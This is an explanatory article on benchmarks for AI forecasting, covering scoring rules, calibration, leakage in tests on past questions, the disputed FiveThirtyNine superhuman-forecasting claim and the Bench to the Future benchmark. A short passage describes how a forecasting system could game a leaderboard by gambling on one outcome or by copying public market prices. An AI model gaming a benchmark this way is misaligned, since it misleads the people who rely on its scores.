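# Benchmarks for AI forecasting: what they measure, what work they prompt, and how they show that models are becoming capable

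## What a forecasting benchmark measures and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI system predicts real events. Its makers ask the system questions about the future, collect a probability for each, and compare those probabilities with what happens. The systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The questions cover topics such as elections, interest rates, wars, sport, box office revenue and the weather. A score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so most benchmarks also include forecasts from humans or prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

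*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 such questions. One was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. Besides its wording, the question has resolution criteria, which are the rules for settling it (its "resolution") and name the official source that decides the answer. The models had to answer as if on 1 July, using only what was public before then, and the question closed on 16 July with the bank's decision. Without search tools, the models put the probability of a hold between 0.60 and 0.83. With search, none went above 0.30. The bank raised the rate, so the question resolved No.

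Resolution criteria must also cover awkward cases. Another question in the set was whether the Seattle Seahawks would beat the New England Patriots in the opening game of the 2026 American football season. Under its criteria, a tie counts as No, and a postponement past 9 September leaves the question unresolved.

### Two ways to score a probability

Most benchmarks use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

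Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. On the Bank of Korea question, the models' forecasts scored between 0.36 and 0.69 without search and at most 0.09 with search.

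The main alternative is the log score:

Log score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)

The log score is never above zero, and higher is better. Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast world events, bases all its scores on it. The log score penalizes confident errors heavily. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so the site accepts nothing more extreme than 0.1% or 99.9%. Metaculus prefers the log score because it is sensitive to differences between extreme probabilities, and the site wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

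Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters cannot expect a better average score by reporting anything other than what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the probability given to the correct outcome, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will land on six would average 0.72 for the honest answer, about 17%, and 0.80 for answering 5%. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome has the same flaw. In an exercise from Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), students show that the best strategy under that rule is to answer 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to one's belief.

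The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The event happens with probability p, at a cost of (1 − q)², and otherwise the cost is q². The expected cost is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the reported probability q, and it is zero when q equals p. The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p.

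The two scores can still rank forecasters differently. The example below uses four real questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmark and three invented forecasters.

| Question (2026) | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Korea holds its rate on 16 July | No | 50% | 30% | 1% |
| Disney's live-action *Moana* takes more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend | No | 50% | 40% | 1% |
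| India launches the uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 space mission by 15 September | No | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| US Mint releases a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September | Yes | 50% | 60% | 1% |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.250 | 0.113 | 0.245 |
| **Log score** (higher is better) | | −0.69 | −0.40 | −1.16 |

Ben does best on both scores. Chloe was almost perfect three times and badly wrong once. The Brier penalty for that miss can't exceed 1, so she finishes slightly ahead of Ana, who took no side on any question. On the log score, Chloe finishes far behind Ana. If Chloe had answered 0.1% throughout, her Brier score would have barely changed, to just under 0.250, but her log score would have fallen to −1.73.

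Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, but a contestant may care more about coming first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who set out to "maximize my probability of winning" and accepted less accurate answers to do so. The paper also gives the example of a system that is asked many questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. An honest system would average over both possible election results. If the system instead assumes one result, it does very well half the time and badly the other half, which gives it a better chance of ranking first. It is unclear whether language models do this, but with dozens of models on one leaderboard, luck of this kind probably inflates the top score.

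### Easy questions and low scores

The leftover term in the proof, p(1 − p), is the expected score of a forecaster who knows exactly how likely an event is and nothing more. Suppose 10% of the events in a question set happen and someone answers 10% every time. Of every hundred questions, ten score 0.81 each and ninety score 0.01 each, for an average of 0.09. That is better than Ben's score, and it took no knowledge of any single question. On a set where half the events happen, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and a score of 0.09 would show skill.

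*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question, without search. On the questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models from the second half of that year had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, but always forecasting the base rate, the share of events that happened, scored 0.216. The Claude models' lead over the base-rate forecast is roughly half their lead over the 50% forecast, and a small Qwen model, at 0.234, did worse than the base rate. The base-rate comparison slightly understates the models' skill, since nobody knows the exact base rate in advance.

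Averaging also gives some kinds of skill more weight than others. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and none about the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher because lower scores are better, but the first is more useful to anyone who wants warning of rare disasters.

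### Calibration and telling events apart

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Weather forecasters and risk managers care about calibration because they weigh probabilities against costs, so they need the probabilities to be accurate as stated. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not.

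Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals, in which forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between the candidates. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster's calibration is worse, because 20% of the candidates given a 10% chance became pope.

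The Brier score still ranks the two correctly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Murphy called discrimination "resolution", a word forecasters also use for the settling of a question. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Here it is 0.0099, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The forecaster who always answers 1% has no calibration error and no discrimination, and so scores 0.0099. For the informed forecaster, poor calibration adds 0.0005 and discrimination subtracts 0.0019, which gives a score of 0.0085.

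Current models with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. Wang and colleagues measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened in each bin. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate overall, but the average gap was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Yardsticks

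Because a raw score depends so much on the questions, it is more informative to compare forecasters on the same questions. The weakest baseline is to answer 50% every time. Metaculus rescales the log score so that this baseline earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The models did worse on average than this baseline on 76 of Wang and colleagues' 287 questions, both with and without search. The base rate is harder to beat, for the reasons above.

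*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts who were first identified in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. The 500 members of the public each spent an hour on 20 questions from a set of 200. The 39 superforecasters had nine days and could see one another's reasoning for the second half of that time. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with access to human crowd forecasts on some of the questions and 0.136 without them. Those models are long obsolete, but the 0.025 gap between the public and the superforecasters gives a sense of scale for later results.

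Both human scores came from median forecasts. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members because individual errors partly cancel out. Metaculus calls its combined forecast the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The superforecaster score in the ForecastBench comparison uses the median forecast of about eight people per question, so it is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster's score. Metaculus also pays a group of Pro forecasters, selected for past accuracy, and compares bots with them using head-to-head scores.

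Market prices are the last common baseline. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and researchers have found liquid markets hard to beat. Wang and colleagues could match 54 of their questions to markets on Polymarket. They reported results on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. With search, six of the models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Without search, every model scored below the market. This is good evidence that models with search can forecast about as well as these particular prices, but 54 questions is a small sample and some of the markets were tiny. A price set by a handful of people is much easier to beat than a price on a national election. Among the markets from which the researchers took questions, the median lifetime trading volume was about $10,400 and the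 smallest was $732.

Another weakness of using crowd forecasts and market prices for comparison is that they are public. A model that finds the price can copy it and match human performance without any forecasting ability. Wang and colleagues blocked 14 prediction-market sites for this reason. Paleka and colleagues would rather give every model the price and measure how much each model improves on it.

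### What the task demands

A forecaster has to find the relevant information, decide how much weight to give each piece, and settle on a probability that is neither underconfident nor overconfident. Wang and colleagues kept records of their models' research, and the four questions in the table above show models succeeding or failing at each of these steps.

On the Bank of Korea question, finding the information was enough. Models without search extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates, but with search they all changed their forecasts after finding a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and accelerating inflation. On the Indian space mission, some models relied on a launch window relayed on social media over more recent guidance from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of the year or later. On the Trump coin, models correctly found that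 a gold coin takes many months to produce, but they applied this to every Trump coin and missed a $1 coin that the Mint had fast-tracked. On *Moana*, they gave probabilities from 0.72 to 0.99 because nearly all the published box-office forecasts were high, and those that found pessimistic forecasts treated them as remote possibilities. The film took $43.1 million, below every published forecast, so perhaps no amount of research would have produced the right answer, though it could have justified less confidence.

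Across the whole benchmark, the amount a model gained from search correlated only weakly with its accuracy without search (a rank correlation of 0.24) but strongly with the number of pages it read (0.83). With only eight models this is suggestive at most, but it fits with what developers report about the software around a model.

That software, called a scaffold, runs the model's searches, supplies its prompts and combines its answers. A model and its scaffold together make a bot, an automated system that submits forecasts without human judgment on each question. Some benchmarks test models, some test bots, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) tests both, with one leaderboard for models that all receive the same prompt and separate tournaments for bots that outside developers build. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and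 adds that clever prompting cannot make a weaker model as good as the best. A rising score in a bot tournament may therefore reflect better models, better scaffolds or both.

### Live tests and tests on past questions

Many AI benchmarks become less useful over time because developers train new models on text that includes the questions and answers. A model can then recall an answer without working it out. It can't recall an outcome that doesn't exist yet, so Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench using only questions with no known answer at the time of the forecast. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of live test the gold standard.

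When a benchmark asks about future events, researchers must wait weeks or months for a useful number of outcomes, and some ForecastBench questions run for ten years. Developers may have replaced a model by the time its score is reliable. Models that enter in different months also face different questions, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. ForecastBench publishes adjusted scores to account for this.

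The faster method is to ask about events that have already happened and let the model use only information from before they did. Researchers call this backtesting or pastcasting. Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses this method and can score a new model within hours. The danger is leakage, which happens when information about the outcome reaches the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between leakage through the data a model receives with the question and leakage through its training.

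Search engines often leak later information, even with date filters, because publishers update old pages without changing the date and the engines' rankings of old pages reflect present-day knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American electoral procedure, a connection that few people would have made before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a 2025 test contains only settled questions and includes one from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

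Even a little leakage can improve a model's Brier score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as moving a forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would have been without leakage to the true outcome. The error shrinks to 1 − w of its original size, and because the Brier score squares errors, the score falls to (1 − w)² of its original value. For example, suppose a model would have given a 50% chance to an event that happened, but a faint memory of the news moves its forecast to 75%. Its penalty falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, so moving halfway to the true outcome removes about three quarters of the penalty.

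Leakage of this kind is also hard to detect. The usual check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, which made them look contaminated. This is probably because a model knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later. They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish this effect from leakage. An auditor needs additional evidence, such as a comparison with a similar model whose training ended too early to include the outcomes.

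Careful design can reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues chose a forecast date after their main models' training cutoffs and gave the models an archive of pages captured before that date. They also allowed live web search, but a separate model that couldn't see the question withheld any page that seemed to contain later information, rejecting 16% of about 300,000 pages. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the total improvement from search, so leaked pages from the live search cannot explain most of it. Still, the question-writing software could see the outcomes when it wrote some of the questions, and hindsight of that kind may affect which questions a test contains.

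### Why build such tests

Lukas Finnveden argued in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), that a good forecasting benchmark can inspire work for a long time and also demonstrate what AI can do. The first claim is about whether, once the benchmarks existed, developers built better forecasters, funders paid for them and anyone used the results. The second, that benchmarks make it clear when models are becoming seriously good at forecasting, depends on the tests themselves. Governments and AI companies will take a result as a reason to rely on AI forecasts only if they can rule out easy questions, weak opponents and leaked answers as the explanation for it.

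## FiveThirtyNine: a 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting and the faults in its test

In 2022 a group that included Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), released Autocast, a dataset for testing language models on questions from forecasting competitions. A contest with a large prize pool followed, and no system came close to human forecasters. By 2024 the dataset was out of date, because newer models had learned the outcomes of its questions in training.

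Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, collected newer questions from five forecasting sites and built a system around GPT-4. The system broke each question into sub-questions, searched for news on them, summarized the relevant articles and averaged several forecasts. On 914 test questions, its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). GPT-4 without search scored 0.208, and most of the 14 models in the study did about as badly as always answering 50%. The system did slightly better than the crowd, 0.238 against 0.240, when the crowd was unsure and gave a forecast between 30% and 70%, which was about half of all forecasts. Its lead was a little wider, 0.240 against 0.247, on the roughly one fifth of all forecasts where the question was also fairly new and at least five relevant articles were available.

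Halawi and colleagues took precautions against leakage. All the test questions opened after June 2023, when the models' training data ended. They simulated forecasts for each question on up to five past dates, and for each forecast the system searched news archives only for articles published between the question's opening and the date of the forecast.

The choice of simulated forecast dates could have given answers away. One question in the data asked whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023, and such a question can settle early only if the answer is Yes. If the researchers had spread the dates between opening and settlement, closely spaced dates would have hinted at a Yes. They instead used the official closing date to set the spacing, and left out any dates after the question had settled. A question scheduled to run for 70 days therefore got forecasts about 2, 5, 13,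 30 and 69 days after it opened, unless it settled sooner.

### The claim

In September 2024 CAIS announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine, a play on FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting site. Silver had recently guessed that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it already existed. They wrote that the bot beat experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them, and that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine".

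The bot was a simple system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no added training for forecasting. The prompt described the model as superhuman at forecasting and instructed it to write search queries. The model then summarized the articles it found, weighed reasons for and against the event, corrected for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories, and checked its probability before giving a final answer.

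FiveThirtyNine's developers tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, which they took as the end of GPT-4o's training data. They used a search engine's date filter to keep out later articles. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of half the stated margin of error. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this purpose because it usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

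According to a Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), however, the crowd had a slightly better Brier score than the bot, 0.0952 against 0.0999. The bot moved ahead, to 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, which makes a forecaster's probabilities more or less extreme using a formula fitted to known outcomes. The crowd's forecasts were not corrected this way. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, published the same month, FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if they had been. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that a simple bot this good would make much of its work obsolete.

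### The retest and the replies

Danny Halawi, the earlier paper's lead author, ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 other questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Halawi posted the results on Twitter, and they are reproduced in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming* (2024), the announcement's page on the forum LessWrong.

| Test | AI's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | AI minus crowd |
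|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without search, 914 questions | 0.208 | 0.149 | +0.059 |
| Halawi and colleagues' system, same questions | 0.179 | 0.149 | +0.030 |
| FiveThirtyNine, original 177 questions | 0.0999 | 0.0952 | +0.005 |
| FiveThirtyNine after Platt scaling, same questions | 0.0934 | 0.0952 | −0.002 |
| FiveThirtyNine, Halawi's 324 questions | 0.195 | 0.141 | +0.054 |

On the new questions, FiveThirtyNine trailed the crowd by almost as much as GPT-4 had without search. The question sets differ, so this comparison is rough. One person ran the retest informally, and a commenter on LessWrong wanted someone else to repeat it before trusting it. Still, a gap of 0.054 is very hard to reconcile with a claim to match the crowd.

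The original questions were probably easier than Halawi's, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The crowd's score was 0.095 on the original set and 0.141 on Halawi's, and easy questions leave less room for a good forecaster to do better than a mediocre one.

Other critics tried the bot and found forecasts that could not all be true. One LessWrong commenter got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance that it would have one before 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported a 35% chance that Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 people in 2027, and the same chance that it would have 100,000 a year later. These answers suggest the bot was not doing the basic arithmetic that good forecasters start with, though a handful of odd answers can't establish its average accuracy.

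The team had conceded in the announcement that the bot did poorly on very recent events and on questions that were close to resolving, and that it was "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways". After the criticism, Hendrycks stood by the word "superhuman", and one of the report's authors said he had screened for leaks more rigorously than critics assumed. FutureSearch mistakenly wrote that the team had compared the bot with five random Metaculus users rather than the crowd, but withdrew the claim within days. A member of the Metaculus team invited CAIS to enter the bot in its live tournament and offered to pay for the computing.

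FiveThirtyNine's claim was one of several that year. FutureSearch reviewed four papers and thought Halawi and colleagues' was much the best. It still objected to their summary that the system "nears" the crowd, because the system was 0.03 behind and they had elsewhere called a difference of 0.02 large. Another of the four concluded from 31 questions that a group of models was equivalent to a human crowd, but it counted any two forecasters whose scores were within 0.081 of each other as equivalent. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by that standard the crowd was also equivalent to someone who answers 50% to every question.

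Better models soon made such claims more plausible. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. Their Brier scores seemed to beat the crowd's, though a group of experts remained well ahead. Astral Codex Ten, which had headed its 2024 item "Probably No Superintelligent Forecaster Yet", has since published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hatch objected to that piece on behalf of the forecasting company Good Judgment, arguing in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the measurements did not yet justify the excitement.

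### How answers leak into a test on past questions

Paleka and colleagues use FiveThirtyNine as one of the examples in their June 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evaluating AI forecasting. They describe four main kinds of leakage.

The easiest fault to understand is that a page can change after its stated date. A search for "Nihon Hidankyo", limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Oliver Habryka found the same problem with FiveThirtyNine's own example question, on whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. When he searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of 1 October 2023, the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from 19 April 2024.

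Habryka later found that the bot's code looked for a "last updated" date in each page, and Paleka and colleagues note that the bot also discarded articles that obviously contained later information. These checks would have caught some leaks but not all. A page's own date is sometimes wrong. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a page supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. They also found an unaltered 2016 article beside a list of related stories, one of which was about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023 that settled the forecasting question.

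Their study is the best evidence on how common this is. They ran date-limited Google searches for 393 Metaculus questions and had a language model check nearly 39,000 pages for information from after the date limit. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. Only about 1% of the pages gave the answer outright, but a single such page is enough to reveal it to a forecaster.

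They then took 93 questions whose answers the search had turned up and asked a model to forecast them. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages, hardly better than its 0.244 with no pages. It scored 0.108 with only the pages that contained strong clues or the answer. That last score is close to a worst case, since a real system would see clean and leaky pages together. FiveThirtyNine's leaks were probably also milder than the study's average because many of the study's questions dated from 2021 and 2022, and older questions leaked more, since pages had had longer to change.

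A search engine's ranking can also leak information about later events, even if the pages themselves haven't changed. The writer Gwern Branwen gave an example in the LessWrong comments. If some articles in 2023 predicted an Israeli attack on Iran and others dismissed the idea, and the attack then happened, people would link to the articles that were right and forget the rest. A search in 2024 for pages from 2023 would then return mostly correct predictions, and a model that repeated them would seem good at forecasting. Besides "jan 6", Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022 and got prominent results about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas's attack on Israel came later. A search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned nothing about the battle. FiveThirtyNine used a present-day search engine, so it was exposed to this leak,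 but nobody has measured how much the leak improved its results.

Training cutoffs are the third weak point. Developers publish a cutoff to warn users that a model's knowledge may be out of date, but they don't promise that it includes nothing later. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because newspapers had been discussing a November meeting since October. Halawi found that the model's knowledge included Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of a question in the Metaculus data.

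This fault may explain more of FiveThirtyNine's result than the search problems do. Halawi used the same search code, so whatever leaked through search should also have helped the bot in his retest. He changed the questions, and all of his opened after November 2023, too late for GPT-4o to have memorized many of the answers. But memory could have helped with only the earliest of the original questions, so the fact that the original set was easier must have mattered too.

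The last kind of leak comes from how questions are selected, as with the one about Queen Elizabeth. Halawi and colleagues used questions that had been settled by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have been settled by then only if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that such questions made up at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another team's. They published no count for FiveThirtyNine. The Israel question did not have this leak, because its deadline had passed and either answer was possible.

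Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can be worse. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such a dataset and gave it no news. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

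Researchers can avoid most of these leaks by giving models a frozen collection of old pages, as Bench to the Future does. Asking about events that have not happened yet, as ForecastBench does, avoids all of the leaks.

### Gaming and skewed question sets

Even without leaks, a system may score well by copying people's forecasts instead of making good ones itself. For example, users of the prediction market Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning in public, where a model could read it. FiveThirtyNine could have taken forecasts or betting odds from the articles it retrieved, though no critic showed that it did.

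A system can also gamble on a single outcome, as in the American election example. Paleka and colleagues use coins to show how this can beat honest forecasting. A hidden coin toss decides whether a long series of later flips will come up heads two thirds of the time or one third. One forecaster always gives a 67% chance of heads, another always gives 33%, and an honest one, who can't see the hidden coin, gives 50%. Whichever gambler is right averages a log score of −0.64 per flip, the other gets −0.87, and the honest forecaster gets −0.69. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, since each gambler can expect −0.75, but almost always comes second in a long series. Gambling is a less likely explanation for FiveThirtyNine's result, since the test compared a single bot with a single crowd.

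Mistakes in recording outcomes give forecasters another reason to report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. The log score penalizes a 99.9% forecast very heavily if someone records the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of outcomes is recorded wrongly, a forecaster does best by keeping every forecast at least 2η/(1 + 2η) away from 0 and 1. With 2% of outcomes wrong, that means staying between about 4% and 96% even when the evidence justifies more confidence.

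Finally, a score applies only to the kind of question tested, which varies by source. In one large collection of questions, 468 of the 914 from Polymarket were about sport, compared with 18 of the 722 from Metaculus. This fault certainly applied to FiveThirtyNine, whose 177 questions all came from Metaculus, where people submit forecasts without staking money. The announcement described forecasting AIs as about as accurate as prediction markets, although the test included no market prices.

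## Bench to the Future: testing models on questions that have already been answered

Live tests are slow, which makes it hard to improve a forecasting bot. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that a developer who changes a bot's prompt can't rerun last season's tournament with the old prompt, and that luck affects the scores because a season has only a few hundred questions.

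FutureSearch's remedy is a benchmark of settled questions. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues introduced the first edition in *Bench to the Future* (June 2025). They saved tens of thousands of web pages for each question when they wrote it, before anyone knew the outcome. An agent, a model that runs its own searches and chooses what to read, can later forecast the question using only the saved pages and be scored immediately.

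The agent searches with a tool called RetroSearch. According to FutureSearch (2026), the tool first runs the query on live Google. It then drops every result it has no saved copy of, writes new preview text from the saved copies, and returns the list in Google's usual format. If a newspaper updated an article after the question opened, the agent sees only the old version. But the results still come from a present-day search, so their ranking can leak information about later events.

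Saved pages have another drawback. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can't find relevant evidence if the benchmark's makers didn't collect it.

### The second edition

The first edition had 299 questions. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, replaced them with a harder and less correlated set, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2). A model tends to get questions that depend on the same events right or wrong together, so they give less information than the same number of independent questions.

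BTF-2 has 1,417 yes-or-no questions that FutureSearch asked in October 2025 and that had resolved by the end of December. The team started with 1,499 and removed any with ambiguous criteria, doubtful outcomes or answers that someone could have known in advance. The questions come with an average of about 10,100 saved pages each. Most are about government policy, economics, diplomacy and court cases, and a few are about other subjects. FutureSearch's examples are whether Pakistan would record 35 polio cases in 2025 and whether the television series *Only Murders in the Building* would get four Golden Globe nominations.

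Liptay and colleagues gave four models the same short prompt and up to ten rounds of searching and reading. A typical run took five or six minutes, and the agent read between 5 and 20 pages in full. The average cost per question ranged from $0.14 for Grok to $0.55 for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
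| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta (1,300 questions) | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| Always answering 27% | 0.198 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the base-rate forecast of about 27%, the share of questions that resolved Yes. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on it by about a third. Grok had the smallest calibration error of the four models but the worst Brier score, because its discrimination was so weak.

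Opus led Gemini by 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.021. For comparison, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points on every question can expect to lose 0.01, as can one who is off by 50 points on one question in 25 and perfect on the rest. Leads this small are hard to detect with a few hundred questions.

FutureSearch also built a stronger forecaster from several agent runs. Among other steps, the system averages the runs, adds forecasts of related questions and corrects for past calibration errors. It scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions, compared with 0.130 for Opus and 0.125 for a plain average of four agents. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that some of this lead may come from overfitting, because they developed the system on the same questions.

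Fixed questions and pages also let researchers find out why one model beats another. Liptay and colleagues gave all four models identical research summaries and didn't let them search. Gemini came first, at 0.141, and Opus lost its lead, scoring 0.153. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from better research, and Gemini may be better at judging evidence it didn't collect itself.

The agents' records also show where individual forecasts went wrong. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a circular economy bill, on reusing and recycling materials, by the end of 2025. The house had repeatedly scheduled the bill without voting on it, and Opus gave it a 30% chance. Opus's 17 searches covered bill numbers and procedure but didn't mention COP30, the UN climate summit Brazil was about to host. In a second run, Opus came across the summit but still gave only 35%. FutureSearch's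 stronger forecaster gave 70% and cited the summit as a reason for the government to act. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's worst-scoring forecasts and found a serious error of strategic reasoning in 24. In many of these, Opus misread politicians and business leaders by taking their public statements too literally or missing their incentives. The experts thought most of the 130 forecasts were of high quality; good forecasts can score badly through bad luck.

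### Whether the rankings match live ones

A test on past questions is useful for development only if systems that do well on it also do well on live questions. Wildman and colleagues reported that the first edition of their benchmark gave results "comparable" to those from forecasts on live questions. FutureSearch has since described this finding more strongly, saying that the two methods produce similar rankings. In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found that agents using RetroSearch did about as well as agents on the live web, but they tested the agents on 89 research tasks rather than on forecasts.

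FutureSearch's own record is indirect evidence. Its forecaster leads the third edition of the benchmark and, at the company's last update, was second of 284 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. So a team can develop a strong live forecaster by practising on old questions. But one successful system doesn't show that the benchmark ranks other systems correctly, and FutureSearch made the benchmark, the search tool and the leading system.

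The most explicit figure comes from a different benchmark, the Agentic Time Machine. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.92, across 11 runs, between scores on past questions and scores from one week of FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week. This is encouraging but much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the runs came from only five methods, four of which used the same underlying model, GPT-5.4.

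### Three other ways to recreate the past

*FutureSim* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays events in order. Its 330 questions resolved between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models in the study. The agents work from news articles in folders sorted by date, and they gain access to each new day's articles as the simulated date advances. They can also write programs and keep notes. The questions are open-ended, and agents can propose up to five answers to each. This design lets researchers study how agents adapt as news arrives, which is impossible with a single forecast per question.

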